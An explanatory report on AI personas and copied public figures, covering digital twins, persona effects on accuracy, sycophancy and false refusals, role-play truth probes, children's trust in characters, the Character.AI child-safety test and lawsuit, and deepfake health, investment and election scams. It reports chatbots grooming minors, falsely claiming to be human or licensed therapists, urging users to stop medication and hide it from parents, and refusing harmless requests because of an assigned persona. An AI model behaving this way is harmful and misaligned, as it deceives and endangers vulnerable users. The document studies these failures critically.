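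Both studies used private individuals and simple instructions. A model's training data contains far more of a famous writer's work than of a private individual's, so the model may imitate the famous writer better. Fans also do not check their chats with forensic software, so an imitation only has to satisfy the listener, and a model working from a paragraph of Wikipedia satisfied Herbold and colleagues' raters.

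### Copying a person's opinions

An AI that sounds like a public figure may not answer as that person would. *Digital twins* are AI models designed to answer as a specific real person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 new measures, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only 0.20 on average. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person.

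An earlier study had far more promising results. Its twins, built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people, matched those people's answers on a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The two results can be reconciled because a twin can score well on accuracy by giving the answers most people would give. If nearly everybody answers 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, a twin that always answers 3 will seldom be far off, but its answers won't show how one person differs from another.

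*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predicted people's personality scores, the predictions often stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

Public figures should be easier to copy because they have stated many of their opinions in public, but a model's errors about them can be politically biased. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models predict the votes of individual members and found a centre-left bias. The bias also affected how well the models kept to a member's position when they were given counterfactual debates. An AI copy of a conservative politician may therefore differ more from the original than a copy of a social democrat. Giving the models more information about the politician helped, but information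 about a singer's career won't reveal her views on pensions if she has never stated them.

### What a persona does to the quality of answers

Users often tell a model to act as an expert, hoping for better answers. Early studies disagreed about whether this works, and recent ones suggest it depends on the task and the model. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six openly available models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one.

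In one example, Hu and colleagues asked a small model for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. Given the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one. They suggest that a persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts, but they did not test this explanation directly.

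Expert personas did improve tone and format, and they raised scores for writing, role-play and extracting information from a text. Someone seeking advice may therefore get an answer that is better presented but less accurate. But in models trained on worked-out reasoning, almost any persona improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, apparently because the added text encouraged longer reasoning.

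In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported more positive results for expert personas, which usually improved performance or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details about the persona could reduce performance by almost 30 percentage points, and instructions designed to prevent this worked only for the largest and most capable models. This is a concern for familiar characters because almost everything in their descriptions, such as the sea captain's proverbs and temper, is irrelevant to a medical question.

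A persona's temperament may also affect how readily it agrees with the user. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 invented personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed more often. A kindly mentor might therefore be more likely than a gruff captain to endorse a user's plan to skip her tablets.

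Most models agreed less often with a persona than without one. Llama 3.1 8B agreed about 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% on average as a persona. Gemma 3 1B agreed more often as a persona, rising from 37% to 59%. Shah and colleagues think a detailed identity may give a model a position to maintain. Another possible explanation is that the scoring software, which looked for keywords and patterns, missed agreement phrased in a persona's style, such as pirate slang. Many of the opinions in the prompts also had no correct answer, so agreeing was not always a mistake.

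Personas can also make models less helpful. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied *false refusals*, in which a model declines a harmless request. Models asked to judge how offensive a text was refused far more often when the instructions gave them a demographic identity, on average 14.68% of the time. The rates differed between groups and between models. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. A user of such a persona might get no answer to an ordinary question because of the character's race.

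None of these four studies tested a celebrity or film character, and they largely used models that are small or old by late 2026 standards. They give good reason to test a persona's advice separately, since results for the ordinary assistant may not apply to it. Their results can't be used to predict whether a particular AI mentor will give better or worse medical advice than the same model without the persona.

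### When the character would be wrong

A model can't both stay in character and tell the truth when the real figure would have been mistaken. Aristotle, for example, thought the sun went round the earth, so a model playing him must either repeat the error or break character to correct it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that the model still contains the information needed for a correct answer. They studied 15 historical personas, including Darwin, using a *truth probe*, a simple statistical classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity as it processes them. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then tested statements that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that an invisible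 "aether" carries light.

Training a model on 300 in-character answers made it adopt the persona's identity almost every time, but raised the scores for these false beliefs by only 0.05. Written instructions also changed what the model said but changed little internally. More intensive training, on the character's worldview and on descriptions of the model as the character, raised the scores by 0.12 in the larger of two models. The researchers caution that the probe may measure something only related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

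A user would see the difference most clearly when she questions an answer. The researchers inserted a false claim into the larger model's side of the conversation, then asked whether it was sure and added that many experts disagreed. The version trained on sample answers stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 62% for the version with intensive character training. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore work well as a check on a lightly trained character but poorly on one whose builder has worked hard to keep it consistent.

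AI models have difficulty imitating a historical figure's ignorance. Darwin should know nothing about DNA, but the model playing him was trained on many pages about it. In a GBH report (2026) on AI replicas of historical figures, one interviewee said an AI Thomas Jefferson will always have "a little bit of 2026 in there". *Staying In Character* (2026) notes that tests of role-playing mostly check whether a reply matches the persona and provide less evidence on whether the character should know the fact at all. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period writing did not reliably make it write like the period. Only training a model solely on old books was certain to avoid anachronism, and the resulting model was much weaker.

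Yet removing modern knowledge from a chatbot also removes the corrections to old errors. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises talkie, a chatbot presented as coming from 1930, for producing claims that women are intellectually inferior to men and that Black and white people should be kept apart. Many people in 1930 held these views, so the chatbot was faithful to its period. But without historical context, a casual user could take the claims for facts.

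Reckless and cruel characters create the opposite difficulty, because models tend to make them nicer. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models played characters less well the less moral the characters were, with the sharpest decline when they became self-serving. Asking the models to reason first did not solve the problem. This tendency would help explain the remorseful Himmler. Softening a historical figure misrepresents history, but softening a fictional one may protect someone who asks an AI action hero whether to drive home after four drinks. The film hero would drive, so the user is safer with an inaccurate imitation that tells her to call a taxi. Whether the software should drop the character altogether at that point is a matter for rules on role-play.

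### Opinions the dead never gave

When a user asks an AI speaking as a dead person about something that person never discussed, the model bases its answer on what the person said about other subjects, what similar people thought and its general tendencies from training. The user cannot tell the invented opinion from a documented one because the model states both in the same voice. The dead person, unlike a living celebrity, also cannot deny having said it.

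Researchers could test how well a model extrapolates a figure's views by withholding the figure's last writings and asking the model to predict the opinions in them. This would be hard for famous people, because the model has probably already been trained on those writings. If the figure left no opinion on a topic, as with Jefferson on social media, there is nothing to check the answer against.

People who talk to AI copies of dead relatives can face this uncertainty even though they knew the original. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a Fudan University study of 26 people who had talked to such copies for at least a month. One woman showed her AI grandmother a photograph. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this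 or the software had made it up, and the only person who could have told her was dead. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the resulting harm "mnemonic distortion".

Such mistakes do not necessarily spoil the experience. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study suggesting that a copy feels real when it fits emotionally, even if its facts are wrong. That may be enough for a mourner in private, but other people may also have to rely on the copy's words. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family created an AI-generated impact statement for a court, depicting her late brother. However well a family knew someone, a statement written after his death is their judgment of what he would have said, even though the court sees him appear to say it.

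Audiences also ask for things that historical records tend to lack. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025), researchers built AI personas of workers from the past for a museum. The display presented the workers as a group, but visitors who tested the personas treated them as individuals and asked about their opinions, feelings and daily lives. The researchers then made one persona that drew on factual articles and another, called Mads, that also drew on the hero of an early nineteenth-century novel. All the testers preferred personal stories to general descriptions of the period. The personas departed from their instructions in 5 of 38 answers.

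## Are children more easily led by characters they know?

In small experiments, young children learned better from characters they knew and preferred snacks with a familiar character on the packet. The experiments used puppets, a game and stickers, and researchers chose the content in advance. Much of the evidence about AI characters comes from adults who posed as children and from a lawsuit over a boy's death.

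### Learning from Elmo

Very young children often have trouble learning from videos. In 2011, Alexis Lauricella, Alice Ann Howard Gola and Sandra Calvert of Georgetown University tested whether a familiar character would help them learn. They randomly assigned 48 children, all 21 months old, to three groups. One group watched a video of Elmo, the red puppet from Sesame Street, putting cups in order of size and nesting them. Another watched an unknown puppet called DoDo do the same. DoDo had the same Elmo-like voice, according to Graham's *New Study Says Elmo Helps Toddlers’ Early Learning Skills*. The third group saw no video. The children then played with real cups, and the researchers scored how well they nested them.

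Children who watched Elmo did better than those who watched DoDo and those who had seen nothing. According to the summary in *When Seeing Is Better than Doing*, DoDo's viewers did not reliably outperform the children who had seen nothing.

Calvert attributed the result to trust, describing Elmo as a trusted "friend" in the Children's Digital Media Center's *Toddlers Learn Early Math Skill from Elmo* (2012). Another explanation is that toddlers have little working memory, and those who already know Elmo can use all of it on the cups. If so, familiarity helps a child take in a lesson but doesn't make the child readier to believe it. The two explanations can't be distinguished with a nesting-cup demonstration, because it contains nothing a toddler might doubt.

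In a later study, the researchers made an unknown character familiar to toddlers by giving them a puppet of it to play with for three months. They then showed the toddlers the character doing the cup task on screen. These toddlers did better than a group that saw no video, but toddlers who first met the character on screen did not. Those who had nurtured the puppet most also learned most. A character therefore doesn't need to be famous for a child to become attached to it and learn from it.

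### A Dora who answers

*Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, 2020) tested a character who could respond to children, unlike Elmo, who could not hear the toddlers. The 217 children were about four to six years old, and nearly all came from college-educated families. In a computer game, Dora the Explorer, the heroine of a children's television series, asked them to help her pack for a birthday party. For example, three balloons would come down a conveyor belt, followed by one more, and Dora would ask what 3 and 1 make. The children could talk to Dora much as they might talk to an AI, but a hidden researcher listened and picked all her replies from a menu of lines the researchers had written.

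In the first of three studies, children rated Dora on a five-point scale, with questions such as how often they believed what she told them. Children who rated her higher gave correct answers sooner, by almost six seconds for each extra point. This is only a correlation. Children who like Dora have probably watched more of her programme, in which she often asks viewers questions, so they may have had more practice at answering her.

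The second study compared Dora with an adult narrator's voice and no character on screen. Among the 64 children who had not already mastered the sums, those with Dora were no faster. Afterwards, an experimenter asked everyone four similar questions using real stickers, crayons and other objects. Dora's group answered 0.49 more of them correctly on average, with a 95% margin of roughly:

0.49 ± 2 × 0.23 ≈ 0.03 to 0.95

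The true benefit could therefore be close to zero. The narrator was also an unfamiliar adult whom the children never saw, so an unfamiliar cartoon girl might have helped as much as Dora did.

The third study used Dora throughout and varied whether she responded to the children. Children whose Dora reacted to their answers answered an average of 0.68 more of the four questions correctly than children whose Dora continued no matter what they said, as she does on television. They also attempted more of the sums aloud, which explained part of the gain. One child said, "She's talking to me!" Any chatbot can respond this way, whether or not the child knows the character it speaks as.

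### Dora on a packet of gummy bears

Roberto, Baik and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences*, tested whether characters also affect which foods children prefer. For each of three foods, they gave 40 children, aged about four to six, two identical portions in matching packets, one with a sticker of Dora, Scooby-Doo or Shrek. The children tasted both, said whether one tasted better, and chose one for a snack.

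| Food | Better with the character | The same | Better without | Chose the character's packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham crackers | 55% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| Gummy fruit snacks | 52.5% | 37.5% | 10% | 85% |
| Baby carrots | 50% | 25% | 25% | 72.5% |

The taste result for carrots is the only one that could easily be due to chance. With the crackers, 35 children chose the character's packet, although only 22 had said those crackers tasted better. At least 13 must have chosen it for some reason other than taste, and it is sensible to choose by the sticker when two snacks are identical.

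Dora helped children learn arithmetic in one set of experiments and made gummy bears more appealing to them in another. Children's bond with her may explain both results, but Roberto and colleagues could not show that a bond caused the effect on snacks. The effect on taste did not depend on how much a child liked the characters or whether the child could name them, and only 60% could name Shrek. However, a sample of 40 children is too small to rule out such a link. No packet carried an unfamiliar character, so any cheerful character might have had the same effect. The experimenter also knew the hypothesis and may have given the children unintended hints.

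Characters can promote healthy food too. Roberto and colleagues cite research by Sesame Workshop, the maker of Sesame Street, in which 78% of children chose a chocolate bar over broccoli. When the broccoli had an Elmo sticker, half chose the broccoli.

None of these experiments included adults, so they can't show that children are easier to influence than adults, but there are reasons to expect it. Roberto and colleagues note that young children have difficulty recognising that an advertisement is meant to persuade them. Some young children also think of a character as a living friend. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research*, a child's bond with a favourite character can include believing that the character gets hungry or sleepy. Adults in the experiments on labels almost always knew they were talking to an AI, but a four-year-old may not understand what that means.

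### Fifty hours of posing as children

Teenagers know more about software than preschoolers and use AI characters far more. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least several times a month. These figures include all AI companions, whether or not they imitated a known character or person.

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* is the most detailed test of what such characters say to minors. ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, published it in September 2025 with Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. Adult researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Olivia had to register as 13, the minimum age, but told every bot she was 12. Emma, 13, loved Star Wars and had depression. Connor, 15, loved football, and his father had lost his job.

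The researchers chose ten bots to suit each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked with each bot for 15 minutes and revealed the child's age within the first five minutes. They then kept the 26 of the 50 bots that offered ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the user, and talked with each for another 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers raised sensitive subjects in some conversations, and the bots did in others.

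Over about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Each reply counted once, whatever its length, so one long conversation could add dozens to the total. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped to devise the five categories, which are broad. Grooming includes both excessive praise and simulated sexual acts, and emotional manipulation includes both asking for more time together and claiming to be human. The total of 669 is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problem was, and the conversations themselves are more informative.

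Some of the replies were alarming. When Connor said his mother thought the copy of the American football player Patrick Mahomes was an AI, it replied that she "must be losing her mind". Later, after he repeated that he was 15, it offered him marijuana gummies. A copy of Rey, the Star Wars heroine, told Emma that she was too young for antidepressants, encouraged her to stop taking them and suggested how to hide this from her parents. This resembles the film mentor's advice about blood-pressure tablets, but this user was supposed to be 13.

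Chatbots imitating the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan made romantic advances to accounts supposedly belonging to children aged 12 and 14. Both bots are among the published examples but not on the appendix's list of the 50 bots, so it is unclear whether their replies are included in the 669.

The characters' personalities seem to have mattered in some cases. A bot playing Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from Winnie-the-Pooh, told Emma that the only two guests at her birthday party had probably come to make fun of her. The remark fit Eeyore's pessimism, but it was cruel to say to a depressed child. In other cases the bot departed from the character. One playing the Doctor from Doctor Who told a child that the two of them had once been in love and that he used to hit the child, although nothing like that happens in the series.

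The test's main limitation is that no child took part. It shows how the bots replied to accounts with a child's age, but not whether a real 15-year-old would have believed the copy of Mahomes or accepted a gummy. Both groups also campaign for tighter rules, and they chose bots that could hold a conversation and that they expected to appeal to their invented children. A random sample of Character.AI's millions of bots might have behaved better. The results are still strong evidence that the company's filters for minors were failing, since popular bots produced these replies after the user had stated an age.

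The groups did not set out to compare familiar characters with unfamiliar ones, but about a third of the 50 bots on their list were unfamiliar types, such as an art teacher, a stepsister or a homework helper. They did not report how many harmful replies came from each kind. The report's chapter on sexual exploitation, the largest category, describes four conversations in detail, three of them with characters the child could not have known beforehand. Most of those described in the chapters on violence, mental health and racism were with familiar characters. Because the groups selected these examples, they can't show which kind was worse, but they do show that bots without famous names could also behave very badly.

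Two conversations with Amir, a lonely 14-year-old, come closest to a comparison. A bot playing Gwen Stacy, from the Spider-Man stories, assured him that he didn't need anybody else's approval and gave him tips for sneaking his phone into school so they could talk. The homework helper agreed to pose as a school friend when it texted him, so that his parents wouldn't worry. Amir suggested the deception in both cases and both bots went along with it, so their agreement seems to have come more from the software than from the character.

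### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the best-known case of harm, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His main companion there was a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series Game of Thrones. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

Garcia says in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that her son's AI companion presented itself as a romantic partner, took part in sexual role-play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, it did not tell him that it was not human or direct him to someone who could help. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman summarises the allegation that he fell in love with the character and arguably took its replies as encouragement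 to end his life. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his final messages because the company considered them trade secrets.

Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, product defects, failure to warn, and deceptive trade practices. Some were based on what the characters had said, and others on how the company had designed the app. It did not verify ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms.

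The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's words. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway decided only whether it could support Garcia's legal claims.

In the order, which Garcia attached to her testimony, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not yet prepared to hold that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the similarity was not enough, and that the company had to explain how the output expressed anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, in a Supreme Court case about social media, of whether a human being makes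 an expressive choice when a language model does the choosing.

Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over features of the app, such as the missing age checks, but not over its ideas or words, which courts do not usually treat as products. She allowed the claims over features because the harmful conversations were possible only as a result of the alleged design defects. She also found that the defendants owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, but dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

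Goldman objects that words strung together are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is, and that nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what it says. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the First Amendment analysis cursory. Goldman's second objection is hard to answer for human mannerisms because, although they are a design choice, users encounter them only in the characters' words.

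The distinction also affects how much it mattered legally that the character came from Game of Thrones. The design defects Conway listed would have been the same if the boy had fallen in love with a queen another user had invented. Daenerys's identity was closer to content, where product liability was least likely to apply.

No jury considered these questions. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that all the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in a filing of January 7, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, with good cause, reopen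 the case. The settlement did not determine whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

### What Character.AI did about minors

Character.AI first tried to make its service safer for teenagers without excluding them. In December 2024 it announced limits on what teenagers could type and how bots could reply. In March 2025 it added a weekly report for parents, showing how long a child spent on the platform and which characters the child talked to most. When the ParentsTogether researchers set up accounts, the sign-up process did not offer the report. A teenager had to find the setting and enter a parent's email address. As of August 2025, the company did not verify anyone's age.

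In October 2025, the month after the field test and Garcia's testimony, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access that November. It also said it would start checking ages. Without checks, a child could get around the ban by entering an adult's date of birth, much as 12-year-old Olivia got her account by claiming to be 13.

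The ban covered every character, invented or copied, whereas Disney had demanded the removal of characters it owned. The bankrupt company's sale excludes the accounts of teenagers who stayed on after the ban, so they will lose their remaining access if the court approves it. Teenagers who had registered as adults may keep theirs.

### How much the familiar face explains

The attachment that any responsive companion invites probably explains more of the harm than a character's familiarity does. The toddlers in the puppet experiment grew attached to a character they had never seen before, and the children in the third Dora study learned more when Dora responded, although both versions used the same character. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, which is not specifically about children, suggests that personal replies in real time make a bond with an AI character feel mutual. The adults who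 posed as children knew they were talking to bots, yet all of them felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended. Many of the bots, including the homework helper, messaged them during breaks to bring them back.

Similar allegations have been made about a chatbot that wasn't playing any character. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them. These are allegations, and a single case can't show how common such harm is, but a teenager can evidently confide in a chatbot that doesn't have a familiar identity.

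The character's identity may still matter at the beginning. A child who searches for Rey already likes the character, much as the children in the snack experiment reached for the packet with the sticker. Identity may also matter when the persona gives specific advice. A football fan might take a gummy more readily from Mahomes than from a stranger, and a Star Wars fan might listen when Rey tells her to stop her medication. But an unfamiliar persona can claim authority in other ways. One bot Emma consulted was called an autism therapist, told her it was a real person with years of training, and praised her plan to visit an adult she had met online. A depressed 13-year-old could well give more weight to advice from a therapist than from Rey.

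Researchers could safely test whether children are more easily led by characters they know. They could repeat the Dora game with an equally lively cartoon girl the children had never seen, and have each character occasionally make a harmless mistake, such as giving the wrong name for an unusual toy. If children accepted Dora's mistakes more often, that would show she makes them more credulous as well as better at sums. To compare the AI's replies, testers could give the same script to a familiar persona and an invented one on the same model, and have people score the replies without knowing which persona gave them.

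On the evidence so far, if the company had removed only the copied characters, the five invented children could still have talked to the art teacher, the stepsister and the therapist. Ending open-ended chat for minors blocks those characters too, but only if the company knows which users are minors.

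## What happens when health, money or political advice comes from a copied public figure?

Scammers have used copies of doctors to sell supplements and copies of billionaires to sell investments. Campaigns have used copies of candidates to talk to voters. Most documented cases involve fixed videos or recordings, which journalists can find and check, while a conversation with a persona usually stays private.

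### Doctors who never made the video

In August 2025, David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague's email that he was on TikTok. Somebody had altered footage of him at a conference so that he seemed to be discussing "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which a woman sticks one leg out of bed to cool down. The fake version of him then recommended a probiotic from a company called Wellness Nest. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found similar videos of doctors and academics on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and YouTube.

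TikTok first told the university that the videos broke no rules, then restricted them without taking them down. By the time it banned the account, the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views and 2,878 bookmarks. The wife of one of Taylor-Robinson's friends almost believed the video until her daughter pointed out that it was fake.

Taylor-Robinson specialises in children's health, so he was a poor fit for advice on menopause. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, calls the mismatch deliberate. A simpler explanation is that the seller used whatever footage was available, since the same account posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, that seem to come from the same conference. Few viewers would have recognised either man. They saw someone with a professional title speaking at a professional event,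 so any trust they felt was probably in the profession.

Fakes of television doctors are more likely to benefit from viewers' real familiarity with the person. BMJ Group's *The BMJ investigates the rise of videos* describes fake videos of Hilary Jones, Michael Mosley and Rangan Chatterjee promoting products that supposedly fix high blood pressure or diabetes. Jones pays a specialist to find such videos, but they reappear the next day under another name. John Cormack, a retired doctor who helped the BMJ look for them, told AFP that media doctors have worked so hard to seem trustworthy that viewers believe them "even when they make incredible claims". This is Cormack's impression from watching many of the videos, and nobody measured what their viewers believed.

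Several counts suggest that fake medical experts are common online, although many are invented rather than copied from real people. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts posting AI-made health content in English and Spanish. They had 81.5 million followers in total, though this probably counts some people more than once. In South Korea, a public health agency examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on older people's health from April 2026. Of these, 42 used AI, and 24 of those featured fake doctors or other fake experts, according to *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?"⋯AI 사용한 '가짜 의사' 영상 판친다* (Kim, 2026). Only six of the 100 featured a real expert.

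There is much less evidence that patients have come to harm. The security company Bitdefender reports that one viewer stopped taking prescribed medication after seeing a fake video of Norman Swan, an Australian doctor and broadcaster, but gives no details of the drug or what happened next. Malkoç also mentions patients who abandoned treatment and cites Full Fact as one of two sources, but Full Fact's investigation describes no such patient. A research review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found a lack of direct evidence linking wrong AI advice to delayed treatment, misused medicines or deaths. Such harm may still be happening, since a patient who quietly stops a medicine is unlikely to appear in any study of deepfakes.

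### What "Dr." adds to a name

An experiment on social media posts gives some idea of how much a medical title matters when the reader does not know the person. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed 180 people medical posts from accounts whose display names included "Dr.", "MD" or no title. They described how each reader's belief changed with a simple equation:

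new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × poster's position

The average weight a reader gave the poster (w) was 0.183 if the poster had a title and 0.003 if not. On a belief scale from 0 to 1, a reader who started at the study's average of 0.54 would move to about 0.62 after reading a post from a doctor who fully endorsed the statement, but would hardly move if the poster had no title.

Li and colleagues describe the effect as small. They detected no benefit from a relevant profile description or a link to scientific evidence, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A seller can add "Dr." to an invented name in seconds and may gain much of the advantage of a medical identity without copying a real person.

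Malkoç predicts that people will believe a false claim more when an anonymous avatar presents it than when they read it, and more still when the speaker is a fake version of a clinician they recognise. Malkoç expects the second increase to be larger than the first. Nobody has tested this prediction. Li and colleagues' result is a reason to include an invented doctor in the comparison.

Two experiments in Baydili and colleagues' review address parts of this question. Lee and Hameleers compared a deepfake about cancer prevention with the same kind of disinformation in text. The video left people with more false beliefs than the text did, but this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. Xu and colleagues gave 543 people corrections of false health claims. The corrections worked better when they seemed to come from a government health authority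 than from a chatbot or an unspecified source. Naming a trusted source can therefore make information more effective than naming no source, at least when the information is true.

### Therapists who copy nobody

The film mentor told the woman with the tablets that she knew her own body better than any physician. A Character.AI therapist character similarly told a test user, "You know your own mind better than anyone with a clipboard ever could". Two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, ran the test. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports long conversations with five characters that had names such as "Therapist" and "Psychiatrist" and did not imitate any particular person.

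These characters had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions each. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with Prozac, an antidepressant, and with the psychiatrist who had prescribed it. Each conversation lasted 100 to 200 messages.

In the 48th message of the most worrying conversation, the user suggested stopping the medication. The therapist character responded sensibly at first, asking about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor. Within about 16 messages, it was praising the user's bravery. It recommended a doctor's guidance once more, but then gave its own plan for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

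The psychiatrist character took longer to agree. It warned against stopping suddenly and repeatedly suggested talking to the real psychiatrist, but after roughly 90 more messages it too offered to help the user come off the drug. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a particular problem for personas because a model continues the existing text, which by then includes dozens of sympathetic replies.

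Character.AI told users in a notice under every conversation to treat everything as fiction. But one character's description called it "a licensed therapist", and all five characters claimed that conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data with third parties. In an earlier complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint June 10* (2025), a character claims to have worked in therapy since 1999 and to hold a counselling licence.

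The test shows what popular characters will do when a user keeps pressing, but not how often they do it. One person ran all the conversations, had each only once and steered them towards medication. Hengesbach and Winters also did not test a character that claimed no profession, so the professional title may have had little to do with the advice. On the same platform, a copy of Rey from Star Wars also encouraged a tester to stop taking antidepressants. Rey and a nameless therapist gave similarly dangerous advice, which suggests that the fault lay mostly in the software. A professional title could still affect whether a real patient follows the advice.

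### Elon Musk and the retirement fund

Losses from investment fraud are easier to establish because victims have bank records. Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had seen a video of Elon Musk endorsing an investment. He opened an account with $248 and over several weeks paid in more than $690,000, most of which he never recovered. Australia's competition regulator has described a man who lost A$80,000 in cryptocurrency after watching a fake interview with Musk. The man had an account manager and a website that showed his investments growing.

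In both cases, the victim saw the fake before paying anything and says it led him to the scheme. National totals are much weaker evidence that such fakes lead to losses. Americans reported losing $5.7 billion to investment scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That figure covers every kind of investment scam, including those that start with a text message from a stranger, and does not show how much of the loss began with a copied celebrity. It also leaves out unreported losses.

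In 2025, the Guardian and other news organisations used leaked records to report that a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people. Some of the victims had responded to fake advertisements featuring British celebrities, including Martin Lewis, a consumer finance journalist well known for saying that he doesn't do adverts. Investigators could link a victim's loss to Lewis's copied identity if the records showed that his fake advertisement had brought that person in, but they could not link the whole $35 million to it.

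Even then, the celebrity is only one part of the scam. The advertisement collects a phone number, then a salesperson calls for weeks, shows the victim invented profits and asks for more money. Victims lost their money because of Lewis's face only if they would not have clicked on the same advertisement with an invented banker.

### Candidates in copy

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The recording and the consultant's own account made the calls' reach and purpose fairly clear, but it is unknown how many people stayed home because of them.

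The same month, a group supporting Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, launched a chatbot that answered questions in Phillips's voice. Delphi, the company that makes AI copies of experts, had built it using OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent, so it suspended Delphi's account.

Yoon Suk-yeol let his party make an avatar of him for South Korea's 2022 presidential election, and recorded about 20 hours of audio and video for it. The avatar answered voters' questions online in a more playful manner than his own. His staff wrote the answers, so the campaign had approved every line, which is impossible with a model that composes its own replies. Yoon won by less than one percentage point, so even a small influence could have decided the race, but there is no good way to tell whether the avatar did.

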